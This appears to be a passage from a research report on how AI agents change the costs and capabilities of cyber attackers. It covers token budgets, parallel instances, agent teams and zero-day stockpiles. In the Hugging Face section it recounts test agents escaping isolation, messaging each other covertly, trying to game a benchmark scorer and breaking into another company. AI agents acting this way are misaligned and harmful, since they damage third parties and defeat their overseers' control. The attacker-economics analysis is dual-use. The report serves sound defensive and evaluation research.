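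The cost per success also depends on the token budget for each attempt. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, much of the money goes to attempts that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell and then rose as they allowed more tokens. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the smaller budget and 167 million with the larger. Long attempts are worse value in this example, but an attacker who expects only one chance at a target might still pay for them.

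These runs are cheap relative to RAND's budgets. OC1, the amateur level, allows up to $1,000, which would pay for five median GPT-6.2 Astra runs. OC2's $10,000 would pay for 59, and OC3's $1 million for almost 6,000. These budgets are a better comparison for a token bill than the billions in a state's programme budget, but they have to cover the whole operation, not just tokens.

### What the sum leaves out

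Dividing a token bill by a success rate on a range omits several costs that a real attacker would face:

- **Failed preparation.** An attacker may spend weeks on companies it never gets into, and the successful operations have to cover that time.
- **Accounts.** Anyone who uses a commercial model for crime needs accounts that don't lead back to him, and new ones whenever the vendor closes them.
- **Infrastructure.** The attacker has to pay for the servers that AISI supplied free of charge.
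- **Loss of access on detection.** A failed run on a range costs only its tokens. A failed intrusion can alert the victim, who may close the way in, and it can expose servers and tools that the attacker had meant to use elsewhere.
- **Training the model.** RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two older models. A paying customer contributes to such costs through the token price, while someone who downloads an open-weight model contributes nothing.

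A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these costs could matter. Suppose the tokens for an attempt cost $168 and a foothold in the target's network costs $2,000. The target detects half of all attempts, and each detection costs the attacker $10,000 in lost servers, accounts and preparation. One attempt in four succeeds. The average attempt costs $7,168 ($168 + $2,000 + half of $10,000), so each success costs about $28,700. If the tokens were free, a success would still cost $28,000. This attacker would gain far more from a lower risk of detection than from cheaper tokens.

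The costs would be different for a criminal who attacks thousands of poorly defended companies and doesn't mind which ones he gets into. Footholds might cost him very little, and detection by one victim might not affect the others. Tokens would then make up a larger share of his costs, and a fall in their price could make it worthwhile to attack companies that were previously too small.

### What more money buys an AI operator

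Like a state's next operation, an AI operator's next attempt is cheap because the upfront costs have already been paid. A state paid for its own tools and staff, but a developer paid to train the model, so the AI operator never needed a programme budget of its own. For $168, it can rent skill that AISI had expected no model to show in 2026. An amateur on an OC1 budget could now buy several attempts by a model far more skilled than they are.

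The earlier investments paid for different things. A developer's money produced a model with general skills, including hacking, while a state's money also produced infrastructure and access to particular targets. A state's operators also work with legal cover. Buying tokens provides none of these additional advantages. Someone who buys tokens can also lose access to the model if the vendor closes their account, whereas a state controls its own tools. Running an open-weight model privately removes that risk, though at present it means using a weaker model. AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured for open models doesn't predict whether they will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

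Each further gain in success rate costs more than the one before. On AISI's narrow tasks, success rose by about the same number of percentage points every time the token budget doubled. In the institute's hypothetical case of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, reaching 60% at the same pace would take about 2.4 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price, that is roughly $5,500 per attempt, which a criminal group could easily afford. The discussion of earlier research in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats results at high budgets as evidence of what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and results at low budgets as evidence of what is widely accessible.

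Whether the gains continue depends on the kind of work. AISI found that extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helped little where feedback was weak or absent. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. An agent on a network finds out at once whether a password works, but it may not find out for weeks whether a security team has noticed it, which is too late to be useful. More spending is therefore likely to help an agent move through a network more than it helps the agent stay hidden. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra, which improved on attack tasks but barely on evading detection, are consistent with this, although they compare two models rather than two budgets.

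Besides tokens, a richer operator could pay for better software around the model, further training on hacking data, or experts to direct the agents. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would have the investment, training data and expertise to use AI fully in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open models. Zero Energy suggests that ready-made models can now supply more of the skill than this forecast implies, since GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose commercial product. But states can buy the same tokens and add them to the teams and tools they already have. Cheaper skilled work therefore makes every attacker more capable without necessarily narrowing the gap between gangs and states.

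## Parallel instances, staff and organisation

The budget of RAND's ten-person OC3 operation would pay for almost 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Each run is an instance, one running copy of the model, and an operator can start as many at once as it can pay for and the vendor will serve. A large human staff lets an attacker make more attempts, divide complicated work among people with different skills, and keep many operations going at the same time. Copies of a model are much better at some of these things than at others.

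### More attempts

Suppose an attacker runs ten copies of an agent, each with a 30% chance of breaking into a network, about what Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones. If the attempts are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the attacker gets in at least once 97% of the time. By this arithmetic, ten copies of a mediocre agent are nearly as good as one excellent agent.

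The calculation assumes that every target is equally breakable. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds 60% of the time against half the targets and never against the other half, perhaps because those contain no weakness this model can find. A single attempt on a random target still succeeds 30% of the time. Ten attempts on a random target succeed only about 50% of the time, because they almost always break a vulnerable target but never break the others.

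It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect later ones. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a 30% chance that the defenders notice and end the operation, and a 40% chance of failing quietly, after which the attacker can try again. The chance of eventual success is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or 50%, however many copies are waiting to try.

| Attempts | Independent, no detection | Half the targets never fall | 30% risk of detection each time |
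|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last two columns match only because of the numbers chosen, and the problems they describe call for different responses. An attacker facing unbreakable targets should move on to another victim, while one facing alert defenders needs to be quieter. If both problems apply, the chance of eventual success is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%, on the vulnerable half of targets and zero on the rest. That is 33% overall, so ten copies do barely better than one.

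A range without defenders tests only the case where attempts are independent, because a clumsy run can't alert anyone and spoil the next one. The data from The Last Ones in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* come from five independent runs against the same simulated network, so they don't show how success varies between networks. A 30% success rate per run therefore gives a 97% chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds, but only on that network and with nobody monitoring it.

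Results vary a great deal between targets. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which agents try to exploit particular software vulnerabilities. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, despite many attempts. Some of those are probably impossible, however many copies of a model attempt them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the benchmark creators' estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

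*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much defenders matter. Its AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on several undefended ranges, and 0 to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the same kinds of network. On one simulated military network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker off all of the roughly 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the defender tripled the time the attack took and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. Newer models might attack more successfully, but defenders could use them too.

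### Teams of agents against single agents

Division of labour could make each attempt more likely to succeed, which would help even where retrying is risky. Developers imitate it by giving several instances different jobs, such as planning, running tools and summarising results. Each instance has its own context window, so the planning instance doesn't have to read pages of tool output.

*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) compared a team like this with a single agent. With GPT-5 as the model, the team's success rate was 36 percentage points higher in reverse engineering, 40 higher in exploiting memory errors and 28 higher in cryptography. On one memory-error task, GPT-5 succeeded 20% of the time alone and 80% in a team, while Grok-4 went from 20% to 100%. The team took 23 to 30 minutes on reverse-engineering tasks that took the single agent 54 to 65.

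Part of this gain may come from checking rather than from additional agents. Single agents often began with a plausible plan and then couldn't improve it without an outside check. The team had a validator that controlled which findings entered its shared knowledge. A developer could give a single agent a similar check.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) is much less favourable to teams. It tested 13 open-source hacking systems and two plain single agents with simple instructions on 22 web-security challenges. Each system tried every challenge twice using the same DeepSeek model, so the differences came mainly from the software around the model. Harder challenges earned more points, and scores ranged from 18 to 88 out of a possible 130. Three of the top six systems were single agents in practice, including two that had a helper agent but never used it. The two plain agents scored 72 and 69,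 ahead of nine of the 13 specialised systems.

Coordination problems could explain this. Agents lose information each time they pass work to one another, and an early mistake in a fixed sequence of jobs can carry through to the end. A planner that oversees many workers can also lose track of what they have done.

The two experiments don't strictly contradict each other. *When LLMs Team Up* compared its own team with a single-agent baseline, whereas *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compared systems from different developers that varied in many ways besides the number of agents. A well-designed team can probably beat a single agent, but a badly designed one can easily do worse. Neither experiment shows how a team would perform on a large, defended network, and both used models much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

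A fair comparison also has to allow for cost. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites Anthropic's finding that its multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. For that money, an operator could run the single agent almost four times. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in four independent attempts 59% of the time. The GPT-5 team still did better on the memory task, at 80%, but its advantage is much smaller than it first appears. On a network where each attempt risks detection, one good attempt by a team is worth more than four ordinary ones, provided the team isn't easier to detect.

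### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating in an intrusion was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym with their cyber safeguards switched off. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet. Some discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared system that supplied software packages. Many had been stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

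METR, which investigated with a Redwood Research employee, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% were instances of one unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, among other things, but nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could trick the scorer.

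The attack succeeded as an intrusion. OpenAI reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running commands there, they had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

A hierarchy formed within about a day of the first message. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of an earlier agent working on the same task. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. Recipients often delegated parts of their assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

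When an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to pursue it. New coordinators assigned them to separate "lanes" of the attack. The agents also developed conventions for asking others to wait, vetoing an action and marking who was responsible for a shared resource.

Working as a group let the agents run experiments that a lone agent could not have run, because some tests were likely to ruin the experimenter's own task or end its run. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer, since the results would remain on the board after the volunteer had gone. One agent with plenty of budget also agreed, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone, but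 found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Coordination often failed. Agents repeated one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another found that someone had changed files it had asked others to leave alone. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, the group began signing messages cryptographically. Even then, at least one agent seems to have accepted a signature without checking it.

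The group was also conspicuous. Days before the attack, heavy traffic from agents had knocked the shared package system offline and set off a security investigation at OpenAI. The investigators found signs of a serious compromise, but the company's incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the messages. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its systems. By then activity had fallen sharply because many agents, including the 11 most important coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, probably when an outside process ended them.

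Most of the 700 agents worked on the attack for less than a day, so the hours worked give a better idea of the operation's size than the headcount, which is close to the 1,000 people in RAND's description of OC5. If all 700 had worked for the 21 hours between the discovery of the weakness and the mass shutdown, they would have put in 14,700 hours, or about eight years' work for one person, compared with roughly five at OC3 and 100 at OC4. This estimate is crude because many agents joined late or duplicated work, while an agent may get through more in an hour than a person does.

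METR's account may overstate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The transcripts were so long that its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them, and they suspected that these agents may have exaggerated.

### Many operations at once

The Defense Science Board required its highest tier to be able to run many operations at once, and copies of a model can supply much of the labour for this. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used about 79,000 tokens a minute. OpenAI let METR's investigators use up to 400 million a minute, enough for about 5,000 such runs at once if the limit counts all tokens alike. The initial limit of 40 million would cover about 500. However, a single OC4 operation involves far more than one run on a range.

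With labour this plentiful, supervision becomes the bottleneck. METR's investigation also relied on large numbers of agents. Three people used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, and their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, most of which the investigators couldn't check. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An operator running hundreds of simultaneous intrusions would face the same difficulty, and one agent's bad decision could alert a victim before anyone reviewed it.

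Operations also have to stay separate, or the discovery of one can expose the others. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shared tools, stolen passwords and an outside storage account. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same incident partly because that account turned up in both investigations. The agents also tended to converge on one target. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. A human operator could assign agents to separate targets and stop them from communicating, but the agents would then lose the benefits of sharing what they found.

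### What copies of one model lack

Ten copies of a model may all make the same mistake. If each copy has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97% if they fail independently, but only 30% if they always fail together. Real models behave somewhat differently from run to run, so the true figure lies in between, and nobody has measured it for intrusions into defended networks.

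The Hugging Face attack shows how far a shared mistake can spread. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their ExploitGym tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated judge would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR understood that OpenAI's version had no such judge, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to get round the judge they expected, and attacked another company in the process. People share false beliefs too, but a staff with different training and experience is more likely to include someone who doubts them. Combining models from several developers might help, since each would have less influence on the result.

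Copies also share the same gaps in expertise. A single model may know more about more subjects than anyone on an OC4 team, so a lack of breadth is probably not the main problem. But if a model is weak at evading detection, as GPT-6 Astra was in Irregular's tests, none of a hundred more copies would be better at it. Telling an instance to act as an expert doesn't give it new knowledge. Further training can, but *Hackers or Hallucinators?* notes that this requires good data and can make the model worse at general tasks.

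AI agents can keep some of the institutional memory that Zhang requires for his highest organisational tier. An instance keeps nothing after its run ends, but it can leave notes, as the agents on the message board did. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package system. Training can also preserve habits. The research model had gone through training while agents were already leaving one another messages, and after OpenAI wiped their earlier message board on 6 July, agents had set up a new one by 8 July. These examples cover days or weeks, but a spy may have to remember what matters about a victim for years.

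People who can meet an employee or enter a building, as members of RAND's OC4 and OC5 teams can, are harder to replace with AI agents. Agents can write to people, though. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent had access to an email account and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It first asked the other agents for permission, and ethical objections stopped them from trying. An operator could probably train a model not to raise such objections, but running more instances doesn't let an attacker open a crate and tamper with the computer inside. An attacker still needs people for that, though perhaps far fewer than RAND's hundred if AI agents do most of the computer work.

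## Finding zero-days and holding a stockpile of them

Tampering with a crate takes a person, but an operator can divide the search for unknown software flaws among thousands of instances of an AI model. AI companies have shown that their models are good at this search. However, building a stockpile of zero-days like a state's takes more than finding flaws.

Suppose an intelligence service wants to get past a foreign ministry's firewall. One of its researchers finds a flaw in that brand of firewall, but at first the flaw may only let them crash the device. Someone then has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control, and make it work on the first attempt against the version the ministry runs. The service keeps the exploit secret until it needs it, along with exploits for products its other targets use. When the vendor fixes the flaw, the service has to find another to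 keep a way past the firewall.

RAND lists "finding and exploiting individual zero-days" and "direct access to zero-days at scale" as separate attack methods. An attacker with one zero-day has to look for victims who use the affected product, while an attacker with a large supply can choose a victim first and expect to have a zero-day that works against them. The experts' disagreement about access at scale isn't surprising, since outsiders usually learn of a secret flaw only after an attacker has used it or someone else has found it.

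### How long a zero-day stays secret

The most useful public data on zero-day stockpiles come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of exploits in private hands. It examines how long a zero-day stays undiscovered and how often someone else finds it independently. RAND had rare access to more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public (Federal Times, 2017).

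The flaws had an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. The Intercept (2017) noted that vendors fixed severe flaws no faster than minor ones, and flaws in widely available programs no faster than others.

These numbers are close to what one would expect if every secret flaw had the same chance of being exposed each year, whatever its age. With an average life of 6.9 years, that chance would be about 13% a year. A quarter of the flaws would be exposed within 2.0 years, and a quarter would still be secret after 9.6 years. An owner who can't tell which flaws will last has a good reason to keep spares.

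The study also found that two parties seldom discover the same zero-day. This supports the case for hoarding, because a government that publishes a flaw its adversary doesn't know about helps the adversary protect itself and gains nothing. But the sample ends in 2016, when people did nearly all the searching, and it includes only flaws that somebody had thought worth exploiting. Another RAND estimate, based on publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, put their average life at about three years in IT infrastructure, longer than in other kinds of software. A public catalogue leaves out flaws that are still secret, so the estimate probably understates how long flaws last.

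Once someone had found a flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days. The study attributed most of an exploit's price to its usefulness and scarcity rather than to this labour. blkstone (2017), in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, quotes the study's finding that one research firm charged three to five times the prices that Zerodium, a company that buys exploits, listed in 2016. If scarcity sets the price, AI would have to increase the supply of exploits, not just save labour, to make them much cheaper.

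### Who uses zero-days

Money can also buy access to someone else's stockpile. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit 100 vulnerabilities before a patch was available in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google attributed 42 of the 2025 cases to a type of attacker. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), it attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, and 15 to state espionage groups. It attributed the other nine to criminals. The counts for all three groups include probable cases.

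| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Criminals seeking money | 9 | 21% |

In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to the vendors than to states' own espionage groups. Among the state groups, those linked to China used the most, at least ten, which was twice as many as in 2024. Google attributed five to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, so one year's figures are weak evidence of a country's capability.

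The counts include only the zero-days that attackers used and investigators noticed, and the number attackers hold may be very different. A country that used ten in 2025 could have had no others or several hundred in reserve. Google thinks it misses many attacks on routers and firewalls, because most of these devices can't run software that looks for intruders. Some attacks in 2025 combined three or more vulnerabilities, so the 90 zero-days counted that year gave attackers fewer than 90 separate ways in.

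States can add to a stockpile through espionage as well as research. In one 2025 campaign, China-linked spies stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. Charrier and colleagues think the spies could use the stolen material to find new flaws. They also see signs that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits, so several teams can use one discovery.

### What AI models have found in real software

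Google's Big Sleep agent found its first real-world zero-day in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. TechInformed reported that OpenAI followed with a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed its team had found more than 500 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. The count was much higher with Mythos Preview.

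In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each instance of the model a different file, starting with the files the model rated most promising. Another instance then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

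A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means about 50, each cost less than $400 on average. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. On these figures, which are the developer's own, a search like the one on OpenBSD would exceed the $10,000 ceiling of an OC2 operation but fit easily within an OC3 budget. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at about three times the token prices OpenAI later set for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a similar search may now be cheaper.

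A $400 finding is not equivalent to RAND's $500,000 Chrome exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues thought the best-known FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and the model failed to build a working exploit for another flaw, in software that runs virtual machines.

Mythos Preview is nevertheless much better at writing exploits than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026) calls these "new zero-day exploits", but Mozilla had already patched the flaws, so the exploits would work only against people who hadn't updated. A test on about a thousand open-source projects is more relevant to stockpiles. In one run on each of about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview hijacked the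 execution of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 hijacked none. In another case, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. That is far quicker than RAND's median of 22 days, though Anthropic chose which successes to describe.

Jowers also suspects that the model had memorized a published analysis of the OpenBSD flaw. This is unlikely, because the flaw was unknown and nobody could have published an analysis of it. The model may have learned from similar flaws, as human researchers do.

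Anthropic has since given the model to companies and open-source developers under a programme called Project Glasswing. In May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, which stood as follows on 2 November.

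| Stage | Findings | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Anthropic's models alone |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Security firms working with Anthropic |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic sent 3,225 of these without the firms' review |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers, as counted by Anthropic |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't fix. Among 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

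Independent checks are less favourable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on the other nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). More than half of the reports were therefore false alarms, though one heavily scrutinised program may not be typical. False alarms are probably a bigger problem for maintainers than for an attacker, who can let the model test its own exploits and discard the ones that fail.

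Bruce Schneier, a security expert, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. The security company VulnCheck has tried to check them from public records. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November it had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but attackers exploit few vulnerabilities of any kind, and Anthropic had reported these so that maintainers could repair them. The low number exploited is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could do by keeping such findings secret. HotHardware reports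 that Google has confirmed one case of attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

Anthropic's backlog of several thousand confirmed, unpatched flaws is a kind of stockpile. Most of the flaws would probably never make a useful exploit, and Anthropic intends to report them. But a spy who stole the list would get many zero-days without searching for them.

### Would AI create stockpiles or destroy them?

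A simple model helps to test two opposed claims, that AI gives anyone a stockpile and that AI-aided patching destroys the existing ones. If an attacker adds exploits at a steady rate, its stock eventually settles at:

stock = exploits added per year × average secret life in years

Suppose an attacker adds ten working zero-day exploits to its stockpile each year, not counting candidate flaws. If each exploit stays secret for seven years on average, the stockpile eventually reaches 70. If that average falls to one year, the same effort sustains only ten.

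A stockpile takes time to reach its long-run level. The table assumes that every exploit has the same risk of exposure, regardless of its age, as RAND's data roughly suggest.

| Attacker | Added per year | Average secret life | Stock after one year | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer without AI | 10 | 7 years | 9 | 70 |
| Newcomer with AI, few others find the same flaws | 100 | 7 years | 93 | 700 |
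| Newcomer with AI, others soon find the same flaws | 100 | 3 months | 25 | 25 |
| State with 70 exploits, faster patching | 10 | 1 year | 32 | 10 |
| The same state, now also using AI | 70 | 1 year | 70 | 70 |

Without AI, the newcomer needs almost five years to collect half as many zero-days as the state's 70. The strongest argument that AI gives anyone a stockpile is that an agent that finds exploits ten times as fast could close the gap within a year, provided the flaws stay secret.

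Stockpiled zero-days may not stay secret for long if defenders search the same software with similar models. VulnCheck counted 1,654 entries marked as duplicates among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, or 23%. Anthropic applies this label when a finding turns out to be the same bug as another of its own, not when someone else found it first, as VulnCheck interprets it. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic's models often find the same flaws, even though the company tried to spread the search. An attacker using a similar model would probably have more discoveries in common with defenders than the people in RAND's study had with one another.

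A large stock may also contain nothing useful against a chosen target. If one exploit in twenty works on a product that a particular ministry uses, only about five of the newcomer's 93 exploits are useful against that ministry, and about one of the 25. A criminal who will attack anyone can use nearly the whole stock. So the claim that AI gives anyone a stockpile is more plausible for criminals than for spies with a list of targets.

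The opposite claim depends on how quickly vendors can patch hoarded flaws. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but some maintainers had asked it to report bugs more slowly because they couldn't keep up. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws it had reported. Money may help, and TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to automate patching. An exploit still works, though, on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

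Patching also has to cover the products that the state's exploits target. Suppose 40 of the state's 70 exploits are for software that defenders now scan thoroughly, and their average life falls from seven years to one. The other 30 are for products nobody scans. The long-run stock falls to about 36, compared with 10 if defenders scanned every product that thoroughly. State espionage groups favour network equipment, and Glasswing's launch partners include two large makers of it, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, so less of this equipment may now go unscanned.

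The number of flaws left to find is also unknown. If a browser contains 300 exploitable flaws and its maker repairs 271, a spy who holds a few of them will probably lose nearly all. If it contains 10,000, the same repairs remove less than 3% of them, and the spy will probably lose few or none unless the spy and the maker tend to find the same flaws. According to HotHardware, Mozilla has argued that AI could end the era of zero-days. That would require the number of flaws to be small enough for defenders to find and repair them all.

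If exploits stayed secret for less time, newcomers would gain on states, even if everyone's stockpile shrank. When exploits last seven years on average, much of a state's stockpile is old discoveries that a newcomer can't quickly match. If the average fell to one year, a newcomer who found exploits as fast as the state would reach 63% of its long-run stockpile in the first year. The state's remaining advantage would be how fast it can replace the exploits it loses, and an AI operator can pay to find replacements faster.

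### How to test for a stockpile

A range with planted flaws tests whether an agent can recognise and use them. Finding them doesn't give the agent a way into any real company. Zero Energy had no planted route, but its systems lacked recent patches, so an agent could have succeeded there without using a flaw unknown to the vendor. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can write exploits for particular vulnerabilities, but provides little evidence of how it would find its own. None of these tests requires the agent to keep anything secret or to replace an exploit that stops working.

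A better test would start with a real organisation's list of products, all fully patched, including some whose source code isn't public. The agent would have to stay within a fixed budget and produce exploits that work the first time on machines it hasn't seen. The testers would report the flaws to the vendors, install the patches when they arrive, and measure how long the agent takes to find another way into the same products.

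Measuring directly how long a flaw stays secret would mean leaving users exposed for years. Testers could instead estimate it from how often separate teams find the same flaws. If two teams working independently each find 100 flaws in a program and 20 are the same, there are roughly 100 × 100 / 20, or 500, flaws that such teams could find. If 80 are the same, there are only about 125, and a stockpiled flaw would be much more likely to turn up in someone else's search. The teams would have to use different models, because two copies of the same model would find too many of the same flaws and make the estimated total too low.

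## Attack infrastructure and state privileges

An attacker with a working exploit still needs somewhere to launch it from. If a spy attacks a foreign ministry from her own office, its security staff can find the office's internet address in their logs, block it, and probably work out who she is. Attack infrastructure is the equipment and services that help her avoid being blocked or identified and keep the operation running. Relays pass her traffic through other people's machines, so it seems to come from elsewhere. Control servers send commands to the computers she has taken over and collect the results. She also needs accounts with companies that provide email, web addresses, hosting or AI models, and computing power to run her software.

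AISI supplies the attack machine and nobody traces its connection, so the ranges don't test whether an AI agent could obtain its own attack infrastructure. Suppose one agent can rent servers under a false name and replace them whenever a defender blocks them, while another can't open an email account. If they are equally good at moving through a network, they will get the same score on Zero Energy.

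### Who can take the infrastructure away

The Diamond Model, a framework for analysing intrusions that Caltagirone and colleagues published in 2013, describes an attack in terms of the attacker, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victim. It separates infrastructure that the attacker owns or fully controls, such as a server in the attacker's basement, from infrastructure, such as a hijacked home router, that belongs to an intermediary, who may know nothing about the attack. The attacker also depends on service providers, including internet companies and the registrars that sell web addresses.

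An attacker can lose access to other people's equipment more easily than to its own. A household can replace a compromised router, and a hosting company can close an account once it learns what the customer is doing. To take away a server on the attacker's own premises, someone has to find the building and have the power to enter it. But owned equipment can be traced to its owner, so even an attacker with plenty of servers has good reason to route its attacks through other people's machines.

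Attackers can buy or rent most of this infrastructure. The Atlantic Council's *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) describes markets for exploits, malware, command-and-control systems, training, and the management of operations. A criminal group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could therefore pay specialists for much of the infrastructure it can't build.

### A relay network of 260,000 devices

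In September 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners exposed a botnet, or network of hijacked devices, that Chinese hackers had been using (NSA, 2024). *Cyber security agencies call out PRC-linked ‘botnet’ and provide mitigation advice*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), names its operator as Integrity Technology Group, a China-based company. The botnet had been active since mid-2021 and by June 2024 contained more than 260,000 devices, including office routers, firewalls and storage drives. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said hackers could use it to hide their identities while breaking into American networks. The authorities disrupted the botnet a little over three years after it began, according to *FBI*, a report in the trade publication CRN.

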